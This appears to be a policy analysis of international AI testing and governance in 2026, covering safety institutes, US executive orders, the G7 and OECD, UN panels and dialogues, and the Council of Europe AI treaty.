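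The members also have an interest in whose methods become common. The Network's document builds on NIST AI 800-2, a set of practices the American centre had released in draft, and refers to it about ten times. For software, it suggests Inspect, which AISI created, and Moonshot, from Singapore. It also refers readers to a testing guide by IMDA, Singapore's telecoms and media regulator.

There is nothing wrong with using good existing work, and a rule about keeping practice questions separate from final ones seems unlikely to benefit any one country. The choice of software or benchmark is less neutral. A company whose engineers already use the recommended tools will spend less on compliance, and a benchmark written in English favours models trained mostly on English. According to the guidance itself, automation can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score.

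The Network is probably best described as doing measurement science that its members can turn into standards. Some members have said they intend to do so.

### The EU's member enforces the law

The EU belongs to the Network through the European AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The Office supervises compliance with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can ask developers for information and evaluate their models itself. From August 2026, the Act lets the Commission fine a company that breaks these rules up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

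This makes the EU's member both a tester and a regulator. When its staff discuss what counts as a sound evaluation with British or Japanese colleagues, they are also discussing what they might later demand from OpenAI or Google. The other members presumably know this. It may be another reason the July document avoids interpreting results, because an agreed reading of a test score could be used in a European enforcement case.

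European standards bodies also link technical work to law. The European committee on AI writes standards to support the AI Act. Some participants in a July 2026 discussion among AI policy specialists counted its approval of a first standard as a success of the summer, according to Brookings' summary. Under EU law, a company that follows an officially recognised standard can generally presume that it meets the legal requirement the standard covers, so the engineers who write the test method decide part of what the law means in practice.

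### The American centre has a national brief

The American institute has had three names in three years. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

Its tasks include a good deal of testing. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives it the lead on unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as those useful for cyberattacks or chemical weapons. It signs voluntary agreements with developers and looks for hidden weaknesses in the AI of countries the United States considers adversaries. It also leads a taskforce on national security testing with experts from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security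 departments and the National Security Agency (NSA), according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

But the centre's duties on the same list also include representing American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and working with colleagues at NIST to ensure American "dominance" of international standards. So the promise to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network looks like part of the centre's ordinary duties. NIST adds that the centre takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence.

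British and French officials surely bring national interests to Network meetings too, but the American case is unusual because the instruction is written down and one of its targets is regulation by foreign governments, which could include the EU. The Network therefore has one member tasked with resisting burdensome regulation and another tasked with regulating. They can probably agree on how many times to run a test, but they are much less likely to agree on what should follow from a bad result.

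The centre is also becoming less separate from the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, described a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department were one reason. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

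The second account, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), also describes a weak organisation. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. In April it hired and lost a director within days. The next director left after a few months, and the head of NIST now also holds the post. The Associated Press says the second director resigned, while Khanna's letter cites reports that the White House forced both directors out.

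Critics fear that officials could soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could be right, but the evidence on publication currently favours the critics. In a letter, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, cited reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). By November, the Associated Press was reporting that publication had stopped.

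Some results did come out over the summer. NIST's page for the centre links to an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, and findings on Kimi K3, another Chinese model, had reached Congress by August. If the centre publishes results on Chinese models but not American ones, readers will reasonably wonder whether the results were chosen for political reasons, even if each test was sound. But Khanna also complained that the centre had refused to publish findings about content manipulation by Chinese AI.

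### Who sees an American model before release?

The centre has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. These gave it access to major new models before and after release, but did not require it to tell the public anything, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. In May 2026 the government signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put speed first.

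A month later, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave the lead on pre-release access to three other agencies: the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They must consult NIST and several White House officials.

The order sets up the following procedure:

1. The agencies develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations, and decide the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
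2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building has reached that level. The director of the NSA decides.
3. If it has, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together. They might include companies that run critical infrastructure, which could use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their systems.

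All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out reading it as a licence requirement. NIST has even less influence on the second step than on the others, because the NSA's director does not have to consult it about a particular model.

The order combines jobs that the layered proposals keep apart. The security agencies design the measurement and set the threshold, and the government then helps to decide who gets the model first. Adan and colleagues wanted testers not to decide what risk is acceptable, but under the order a spy agency makes a decision of that kind in secret. This has practical advantages, because the NSA knows more about cyberattacks than a standards agency does, and a public test could teach attackers what to try. But outsiders cannot check whether the threshold is sensible.

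Brookings notes that the order does not directly mention testing and gives no purpose for the 30 days beyond identifying covered models. This understates the order, since its "benchmarking process" to assess cyber capabilities is a form of testing. Brookings was right, though, that the order left the American centre's role unclear. Reuters has since reported that the centre plays a role in the resulting framework.

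Its details are still hard to judge. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), the administration finished the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a "de facto" licensing system. Conner also asks whether the framework stops companies from sharing their models with foreign governments, a question directly relevant to the Network.

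If it does, AISI and the other institutes could lose early access to most of the world's leading models. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off, which would be difficult without the company's help, so some sharing continues. The test does not show whether a foreign institute can still see a model before its public release.

The Congressional Research Service identifies weaknesses in the voluntary approach. Developers can decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks. Government systems that hold sensitive details about many models would also attract spies.

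The government has not relied only on voluntary cooperation. In June the Commerce Department used its power over exports to bar all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Brennan Center, a legal think tank in New York, notes that the order had given the department only a consultative role in the classified tests. It adds that the department apparently acted on a tip from another company about a loophole in the models' safeguards. The Brennan Center also doubts that the Treasury, whose experience is with threats to banks, has the expertise to lead on AI risk. Commerce, which houses the American testing centre, can thus restrict a model without waiting for the centre's tests or the procedure in the order.

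### Testing outside the Network

Most testing of AI models happens inside the companies that make them. These companies have the fullest access, the most computing power and the strongest reason to want a good result. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) argues that safety claims still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by outside evaluators they choose. "Entirely" is too strong, since AISI has published results on OpenAI's models under its own name. But government institutes test only some models for some risks, and they too depend on companies for access before release.

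The federation proposes a clearinghouse to accredit evaluators and help fund them, so that they depend less on the developers they examine. Accounting has a similar problem, since companies pay their own auditors. In September President Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. As of early November, according to ABC News, his administration had not explained how it would monitor them.

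METR, an American non-profit that measures how well AI agents complete long tasks, belongs to a small but important group of independent evaluators. The Network's July guidance refers readers to METR's protocol for testing agents, so governments and private evaluators influence each other. The specialists whose discussion Brookings summarised generally agreed that the world needs independent evaluators beyond the safety institutes. Several also wanted testing to continue after release, because models change and people find new uses for them.

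China is not in the Network. In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute under the industry ministry, launched its own project, the International Initiative on Co-building Foundation Model Evaluation Ecosystems. The launch took place in Geneva at a summit run by the UN's telecommunication agency, which also works on benchmarks. Brookings reports that the academy called on organisations worldwide to pool their benchmarks and evaluation capacity.

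There is little evidence yet of what the initiative will do, and it may remain an announcement, as many launches at such summits do. But it invites more countries than belong to the Network, which has one African member and none from Latin America. A ministry in Brazil or Indonesia that wants to test a model in its own languages might find free Chinese benchmarks more useful than a guidance document from a group of ten governments that does not include its own. If the two groups then develop different methods, the same model could receive different scores in Shanghai and London, and governments would have to work out whether the difference came from the model or the test.

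## Do the OECD, G7 and UN only set norms?

In most of the layered proposals, the OECD, the G7 and the UN agree on norms using evidence from scientists and testers. All three have produced non-binding texts on AI, but the OECD also assesses evidence on a large scale, and the UN's telecommunication agency works on methods for testing models. The first binding international treaty on AI came from the Council of Europe, which most of the proposals barely mention.

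### The OECD's principles and its evidence

The OECD adopted its AI Principles in May 2019. Five principles describe trustworthy AI: it should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights, be transparent, be robust and safe, and have someone accountable for it. Five recommendations for governments cover how to support this, for instance by funding research and training workers. Some countries outside the OECD, such as Brazil, have also signed up, and the G20 drew on the text within weeks. The OECD revised the principles in May 2024, partly because of generative AI.

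The principles contain no thresholds or tests. A country could satisfy the accountability principle with a strict licensing law or a voluntary code, so governments that disagree about regulation can all support the principles.

In July 2024 the OECD merged its AI work with that of the Global Partnership on AI. The partnership now has 46 member countries on six continents, most recently Malta and Saudi Arabia, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact*. It grew out of a Franco-Canadian plan for a scientific panel on AI modelled on the IPCC, but it is now part of an organisation whose formal job in AI is to set norms.

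The partnership still gathers a lot of evidence. The OECD's account of one of its ministerial meetings lists projects to track national AI policies, publish live data on computing capacity and investment, and analyse AI agents. The UN Panel and the Safety Report cover some of the same subjects, but neither has the staff to collect economic data from dozens of countries every year.

The OECD also assesses what AI can do. Its capability indicators, published in June 2025, rate AI in nine areas, including language, vision, problem solving and social interaction. Each area has a five-level scale, and the top level corresponds to full human ability. Experts assign the ratings by reviewing benchmark results and other research. This is scientific assessment, not technical testing, and it overlaps with the Safety Report's coverage of capabilities. The scale is easy for a minister to understand but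 coarse, and the mid-2025 ratings are probably too low by now.

An OECD expert group has proposed policy priorities, which neither scientific panel may do. In November 2024 the group, which studies possible futures for AI, identified ten benefits, ten risks and ten policy priorities, including clearer rules on who is liable when AI causes harm. The UN Panel's mandate would have allowed it to list the risks but not the priorities.

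The OECD also runs a public monitor that finds AI incidents in news reports, and it has developed a common framework so that governments can describe them in the same way. News reports are a weak sample because they miss incidents that companies keep quiet, and a chatbot scandal in California is more likely to make the news than a faulty welfare system in a poor country. Still, no other international body has comparable data, and the data comes from real use, which laboratory tests can only imitate.

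The OECD turns some of this evidence into advice. In June 2026 it presented the first release of an AI policy toolkit, which it says gives governments practical help in designing and improving policies. The organisation normally combines evidence with advice. In education, for example, it tests 15-year-olds in reading and mathematics in dozens of countries, publishes the scores and then advises ministers on their schools. In AI it does not run the tests itself, so it covers two of the three layers.

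### The G7's code of conduct

In May 2023 the G7 leaders asked their ministers to work on rules for advanced AI, and on 30 October they issued the Hiroshima principles and code of conduct, according to the timeline in *Hiroshima AI Process* by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American campaign group. The code lists eleven things developers should do, such as test models before release, look out for misuse afterwards, publish what their models can and cannot do, and help people recognise AI-generated content. It does not set a pass mark for any test.

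In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD to find ways of monitoring the use of the G7's voluntary AI code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The resulting questionnaire opened to companies in February 2025. Companies describe their own practices, and the OECD publishes and analyses the answers. It does not examine the models or check whether the answers are true.

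The OECD launched a second version on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. According to the OECD (2026), the new form is simpler, covers AI agents, and asks different questions depending on whether a company develops models, builds applications or only uses them. More than 50 organisations promised to complete it, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI, the operator of the Paris metro and a preparatory school. Anthropic, Google and Meta are not on the list, but they can still submit reports.

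As the framework has gained members, its purpose has changed somewhat. The G7 wrote the code of conduct for developers of the most advanced AI. A report from a metro operator may help other transport companies, but it can't show whether a frontier model is safe.

The G7's digital ministers met in Paris the day after the launch. In their declaration, the G7 (2026) ministers commended the revised framework and promised talks on making different ways of assessing AI risk easier to compare. They wanted the OECD and members of the Network to take part. The declaration also mentions a French open-source tool that combines several detectors of AI-generated content. The G7 has no laboratory, but its presidency can sponsor technical work and invite the testers to take part.

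### Why did the leaders leave it out at Évian?

Less than three weeks later, the G7 leaders met at Évian in France and adopted nine declarations. None of them mentioned the Hiroshima Process, as Brookings points out, although Canada's presidency had reaffirmed it in 2025.

The G7 leaders discussed AI at length. In their *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026), they asked finance ministers and central bankers to look further at AI's opportunities and risks, including those in the financial sector. They also asked the G7's cyber expert group to share more information and identify good practice, "in light of the recent developments regarding frontier artificial intelligence models". Euronews (2026) reported that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other technology companies joined the leaders at the summit.

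Recent events probably explain the change of emphasis. The American order against two Anthropic models came on 12 June, three days before the summit, and the company shut them down worldwide without notice. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) describes how this made the other members' dependence on American AI a leading topic of discussion. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, then said he expected progress within weeks on wider access to American models. Leaders had just learned that the American government could have a model shut down, and a code of conduct for developers would not help with that.

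G7 ministers praised the process in May, so it would be wrong to conclude that the G7 has dropped it. Bitter also reports that the leaders agreed to "impartial evaluations and common standards in assessments methodologies" for AI models. This commitment covers testing but doesn't specify who would evaluate the models. The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027, and the Trump administration may find a voluntary questionnaire easier to accept than most alternatives.

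### What may the Global Dialogue do?

In resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly established the Global Dialogue as a platform "to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned". The resolution lists seven subjects, including safe AI systems, gaps in countries' capacity, human rights, human oversight and open-source software, but does not call for governments to decide anything about them.

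The format suits discussion. Each session has a plenary open to governments, companies and civil society, a segment for senior officials, a presentation of the UN Panel's report, and thematic debates. The co-chairs then issue their own summary, which no government has to approve, so a delegation that dislikes a sentence has little reason to fight over it. In the climate talks, by contrast, four countries were prepared to block a text over the difference between "welcome" and "note".

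At the Dialogue's second session in May 2027, governments will try to agree on wording for the first time, in consultations on "common understandings". The resolution does not specify what form these understandings should take or what happens if one country objects. It requires the co-chairs to take account of earlier summaries and contributions from other stakeholders, but does not mention the Panel's reports.

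The Dialogue could also be short-lived. Under the resolution, it will meet every year, but locations are set only for 2026 and 2027, and the coming review of the Global Digital Compact could end both the Dialogue and the Panel. Some participants in the discussion that Brookings summarised thought governments had authorised only one more session, which is slightly too pessimistic.

### What did Geneva produce?

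The first session drew more than 3,000 participants to Geneva, including over 60 ministers and representatives of more than 1,000 organisations, by CADE's count. Delegations came from 163 of the UN's 193 members. Six months of consultations beforehand had brought in over 1,500 written submissions. Aneja and Gupta (2026) note with approval in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that more than half came from Asia and Africa. Civil society groups sent the largest share.

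Brookings reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A ministry without computers, data or trained staff will naturally care more about getting AI than about restraining it.

The United States took part in the UN's Global Dialogue at a low level. Aneja and Gupta write that it was absent, but Brookings reports that a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, spoke about adoption and economic growth. The EU was more enthusiastic, though even the Dialogue's supporters did not expect an agreed text. In its statement, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the EU called for a "credible, independent scientific baseline" and proposed judging the meeting by the clarity it brought and by participants' willingness to keep working together.

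The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, found four areas of "emerging convergence", according to the UN:

- AI holds great promise for development, but countries must weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still decide which countries benefit, so investment and cooperation have to continue.
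- Human rights matter at every stage of an AI system's life, particularly the protection of children.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a "distinctive convening platform" for working together.

Hardly any government would dispute these four points, which is presumably why the co-chairs could report agreement on them. None contains a number, a deadline or a duty. The last point is also convenient for the UN, as are the Panel's remarks about a UN platform.

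Aneja and Gupta argue that this is not enough. They want the Dialogue to separate the questions that still need debate from the many harms that researchers and campaigners have already documented, and to demand mandatory disclosures and enforceable limits for those harms. They are right that more discussion will add little on sexual deepfakes of children, for example. But the UN cannot enforce such limits against the countries that matter most. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) acknowledges that the process cannot bind the United States or China, and predicts that it will help mainly with technical compatibility among other countries.

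Costa Rica made such a proposal in Geneva, calling for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027 through shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and evaluation methods that work in several languages. Chatham House considers these measures technical and not overtly political. They are probably the most useful thing the Dialogue could achieve soon. But the OECD already has a framework for incident reports and the Network has run joint tests in ten languages, so most of the work would be persuading more countries to use what exists.

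### Benchmarks from a UN agency

The UN Panel may not test models or write standards, but other parts of the UN system can. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) has a study group working on benchmarks for AI. Brookings reports that a workshop on 8 July, during the ITU's AI for Good summit in Geneva, built on that work.

In the ITU's study groups, government officials and company engineers write technical standards, which the ITU calls recommendations. Countries can ignore these recommendations but sometimes put them into law, and poorer countries without their own standards bodies rely on them more. If the ITU's benchmarks spread in this way, the ITU, a UN agency with nearly every country as a member, would be doing much the same work as the Network. There is little sign yet that the leading AI developers use these benchmarks.

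The ITU also ran its own "AI Governance Dialogue" with 53 other UN bodies on 10 July 2025, a year before the Global Dialogue met in the same city. The summary by its co-chairs, from the United Arab Emirates and France, drew on "more than ten thousand stakeholders" from around 170 countries (Al Mesmar and Bouverot (2025), *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement*). It set out ten "pillars" for AI governance, which ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) offered as a contribution to the new Dialogue. The UN therefore had two similar meetings, each with two co-chairs and a summary, and the ITU's annual report added another assessment of the field.

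In July 2026 the ITU helped to launch a commission of about 44 members, including the leaders of countries such as Rwanda, Estonia and Singapore and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. Its stated priority is connecting the 2.2 billion people who are offline. That is a sensible task for a telecommunications agency, but the commission also gives large companies a formal role close to the UN's work on AI. The General Assembly declined to create such a role when it set up the Panel and the Dialogue.

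### China's organisation and Britain's compact

Two newer projects also claim a role in setting norms. One is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed in July 2025. A year later, at a conference in Shanghai, twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to establish it, and its headquarters will probably be in that city. China presents it as a way for countries to build their own AI instead of depending on a small, exclusive group.

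The organisation does not appear to have agreed any rules for AI yet. Specialists in a discussion summarised by Brookings noted that no Western country and few African ones had joined, and described it as more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. They thought China had done more to help other countries by releasing open models. In June, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement favouring AI growth at a summit of Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, but the list of signatories, like the organisation's list of members, does not show what a country would do differently after signing.

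The British project is newer and has more to do with safety. In September 2026, Britain's prime minister said he would use the country's 2027 G20 presidency to act as an honest broker for a global AI agreement (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). He gave more detail to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes four "guardrails" for what he calls a Manchester Compact. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check that developers manage the risks. The public should have good reason to trust that AI serves science and medicine and stays out of criminal hands.

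The G20 includes both the United States and China, so an agreement there would cover most of the leading developers, but it would need the consent of two governments that trust each other very little.

AISI briefed Burnham on the risks in a letter that he then asked it to publish. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. It is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December. Advising a prime minister on test results is ordinary work for such an institute, but drafting standards for governments to discuss involves it in norm-setting. Governments would still have to agree to the standards.

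The United States is the most obvious obstacle to the compact. In September a White House official said the country would press G20 members not to establish new AI oversight bodies, according to Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026). The compact as Burnham has described it would not strictly require a new body, since existing institutes could do the independent checks. But Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), relaying a Politico report, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable among the difficulties.

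Britain has also decided to seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). This makes some sense, because the most advanced models mostly come from other countries. However, other governments may ask why they should accept guardrails that Britain has not yet imposed on companies in London.

### Is any of this negotiation?

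Under the UNFCCC, governments negotiate a text, adopt it by consensus and return every year to add to it. The underlying treaty also gives each government legal duties. The AI processes have some of these features but rarely all of them.

| Process | Do governments bargain over a text? | Does the text bind them? | What follows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNFCCC | Yes | The treaty does, though many later decisions do not | A conference every year |
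| OECD AI Principles | Yes | No | Occasional revision, most recently in 2024 |
| Hiroshima Process | Yes, among G7 members | No; it addresses companies | Companies report to the OECD |
| Global Dialogue | Not before the 2027 session | No | Review of the Global Digital Compact |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Only over its founding agreement so far | No known rules on AI | Member countries set it up |
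| Manchester Compact | Not yet | Not decided | Talks in the G20 during 2027 |
| Council of Europe convention | Yes, until 2024 | Yes, after ratification and entry into force | Regular meetings of its parties |

G7 and OECD governments do bargain. The published version of the ministers' declaration from May has two stray square brackets in its passage on energy. Negotiators put brackets around words they have not yet agreed on, so these are probably left over from an argument. But the declaration does not require any government to spend money or change a law.

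The climate talks also allow trades between countries. A poor country can accept a duty to limit its emissions in return for money to build power stations. It is easy to imagine a similar bargain over AI, in which countries agree to safety rules in return for access to technology, because many governments in Geneva wanted computing power and skills, while richer ones worry about dangerous models. No UN, G7 or OECD process has put both safety rules and access to technology into one text as a bargain.

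### The treaty that neither panel informed

The Council of Europe has gone furthest, by negotiating a treaty on AI. It is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU and best known for the European Court of Human Rights. In 2019 it asked a committee to examine whether a binding treaty on AI was feasible. A new committee took over in 2022 and negotiated the text, according to the Council of Europe. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) describes two years of work by the 46 members, the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States and Japan. Companies, civil society groups, the OECD and UNESCO could attend the committee as observers, according to *Meeting Report 2nd CAI Council of Europe* (2022) by the ICC, a business federation.

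The Council of Europe's work on its AI convention was a negotiation in the ordinary sense. When delegates finished their first reading in June 2023, the EU's diplomatic service reported that the parties would still have to compromise (EEAS's *Council of Europe Committee on AI completes a first reading*). The record of a later meeting describes the search for a legally correct solution that took account of delegations' "divergent positions" (Council of Europe, 2023). In July 2023, civil society groups complained that governments had shut them out of the drafting group (quoted in CAIDP's *The CoE Convention on AI*). Governments often exclude outside groups when they expect to make concessions they would rather not explain in public.

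The hardest dispute was over whether the treaty should cover companies. The United States wanted to leave them out altogether, according to the Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty*. The final text requires each country to deal with the risks that companies create, either by applying the treaty's obligations to them directly or by taking "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows that the EU and Norway chose to apply the obligations, while Ukraine chose other measures.

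The Council adopted the convention on 17 May 2024. The first, interim version of the Safety Report appeared only that month, and governments created the UN Panel 15 months later, so neither could have informed the talks. The negotiators worked mainly from legal and political documents. *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI* mentions, for example, a 2019 declaration by the Council. The negotiators also took their definition of an AI system almost word for word from the OECD.

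The negotiators seem to have managed without a scientific panel because they were arguing about questions no study can settle, such as whether a private company should have the same duties towards citizens as a police force. European human rights law also gave them decades of agreed principles to build on, which climate negotiators did not have in 1991.

The treaty is weaker on questions where evidence would have helped. Digital Policy Alert's *Testing requirement in Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records that countries should require tests, where appropriate, before a system is first used and after major changes to it. But the treaty does not specify which tests to run or how bad a result must be before somebody has to act, and it exempts activities that protect national security. It gives governments little help in deciding what to do about a model that can break into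 computer networks.

Ratification of the Council of Europe's AI treaty has been slow. By October 2026 it had 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). The Council counts all the G7 members as signatories, though France, Germany and Italy are on the list only through the EU. China and India have not signed. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council members, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. It therefore needs four more, and at least three of those must come from Council members because the EU is not one.

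The UNFCCC needed 50 ratifications and took effect less than two years after its adoption. The AI convention has been open for signature for longer than that but has only one of the five ratifications it needs, so it does not yet bind anyone. When it takes effect, its parties will hold regular conferences and report on what they have done, as the parties to the climate convention do. The treaty does not provide for a scientific panel to advise those conferences, though the parties could presumably invite one.

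## Does evidence pass from testers to scientists to negotiators?

UN leaders expected the Panel to supply the science and the Global Dialogue to act on it. At a press conference on 1 July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres said the Dialogue would "begin to turn science into shared action" the following week, and Maria Ressa said the Panel does not prescribe policy because "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva" (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). This expectation was optimistic, since the Dialogue's mandate is only to discuss. Governments can still discuss a finding without acting on it, though, and a test of AI agents in cyberattacks shows how much of the evidence reached them.

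### From the test to the Panel

In 2026 Folkerts, Payne and colleagues published *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. Breaking into a real network usually takes many steps, such as finding a way in, stealing a password, moving to another machine and avoiding detection, and one failure can end the attack. Testers therefore want to know how far an agent gets by itself, and AISI also measures this on its cyber ranges.

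The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites this paper in its July report, but only as one of two examples of a shift in method towards tests in which a model has to carry out a task instead of answering questions. A minister who reads the passage learns that evaluators are building more realistic and more expensive tests, but the Panel does not report how far the agents got in this one.

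The Panel does discuss AI and hacking at length elsewhere, in a box on the "dangerous cybercapabilities" of frontier models. Its main sources are Anthropic, which developed the model Mythos Preview, and Mozilla, which used the model to look for flaws in its Firefox browser. The box describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let a remote attacker crash a machine by sending it two malformed data packets. It also gives scores on CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 tasks in which an agent must reproduce a known vulnerability. The best preview models scored 83.1%, compared with 22.6% a year earlier.

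These results are striking, but they measure a different ability. Finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, and a model that does it well may still fail to find its way through a network. The Panel included the test paper's method but left out its result, and reported companies' findings on a related question instead. Elsewhere in the report, the Panel warns that government experts mostly see the testing data that developers choose to share. Its own box has much the same weakness because it relies on companies' findings.

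The Panel also got one figure wrong. It describes a "1,000% surge" in the number of vulnerabilities Mozilla found each month, from 20–30 security fixes a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. That is a rise of between 1,300% and 2,000%. The error understates the change and probably misled nobody, but governments rely on a synthesis to get figures right.

### From the Panel to Geneva

The programme in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene* set aside one hour on the first morning for the Panel's 58-page report. The co-chairs shared that hour with other Panel members, governments and outside groups, who could offer brief reflections. Ministers then began their prepared statements, five days after the Panel had published the report.

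The EU came fairly close to the cyber finding. In its written statement, it warned that AI could be "weaponised to probe" power grids for weaknesses. Roberto Viola of the European Commission delivered a shorter version on 7 July. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, he said that AI offers criminals the possibility to "actually damage" power grids. The spoken claim is considerably stronger, because probing a grid is an early step in an attack and damaging it is the last. Neither version cites a test or the Panel in support of the claim, although both praise the Panel's findings in general terms.

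Other ministers spoke about testing without mentioning results. Germany's digital minister announced a national AI safety and security institute, which will evaluate advanced systems and advise the government. Chile proposed an international network of "sandboxes" (supervised settings for trying out AI) with common rules. Both addressed who should test AI and how. That is a sensible subject for a first meeting, because most governments have no institute of their own.

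The co-chairs' account of what governments agreed on does not include the cyber finding. The Dialogue had four themes, which Brookings lists as AI's opportunities and implications, the AI divide, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and oversight. Afterwards, the UN published four areas of "emerging convergence". Three of them match themes of the Dialogue, and the fourth is about international cooperation. None matches safe and trustworthy AI, which would cover cyberattacks, even though that theme had its own session of almost three hours on 7 July. The most likely explanation is that governments agreed less about safety than about the other themes.

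The assessments may be changing which subjects governments discuss, even if no particular result reaches the negotiated text. Several participants in the discussion that Brookings summarised viewed the Geneva meeting positively and credited the Panel's report with extending the UN's account of AI from capacity-building to safety and security. They also thought that the Panel and the Safety Report had led different forums to discuss similar risks. The IPCC's figure for emissions cuts took three years to enter a negotiated document, so it would be unfair to expect the Panel's findings to do so within a week.

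### A number that lasted longer

The July report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI kept more of the content of a finding from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI agents. METR measures how long a human expert would need for the software tasks that an agent can complete. A chart in the report shows this time doubling every 6.6 months at first, and every 4.6 months since October 2024. The executive summary gives the doubling time as a range of four to seven months.

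That range seems narrow, but its effect compounds:

growth in one year = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)

After a year, agents can handle tasks about 3.3 times as long if the doubling time is seven months, and eight times as long if it is four months. A government that plans for the slower rate could badly underestimate what agents will be able to do by its next budget.

Bengio presented the number less precisely. In the United Nations transcript, he tells reporters that technical progress has been "doubling every few months according to some metrics", which turns a measurement of certain software tasks into a statement about progress in general. Brookings later restored the range of four to seven months and the reference to software in its briefing for specialists. The finding probably lasted longer than the cyber result because a single number is easy to repeat, but it does not appear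 in the co-chairs' four areas of agreement.

### Who has to tell whom?

Very few rules require one body to pass evidence to another, or to answer when it receives some.

| From | To | Formal duty | Informal links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety institutes | Safety Report | None | AISI supplies nine of the 14 secretariat staff |
| Safety institutes | UN Panel | None | The Panel can cite what they publish |
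| Safety Report | UN Panel | None | Bengio helps to lead both; the Panel cites the report at least seven times |
| UN Panel | General Assembly | Updates up to twice a year | Governments' questions to the co-chairs |
| UN Panel | Global Dialogue | Presentation of the annual report | More than 30 members were due to attend in Geneva |
| Global Dialogue | UN Panel | None | The Panel has promised to consider the outcomes |

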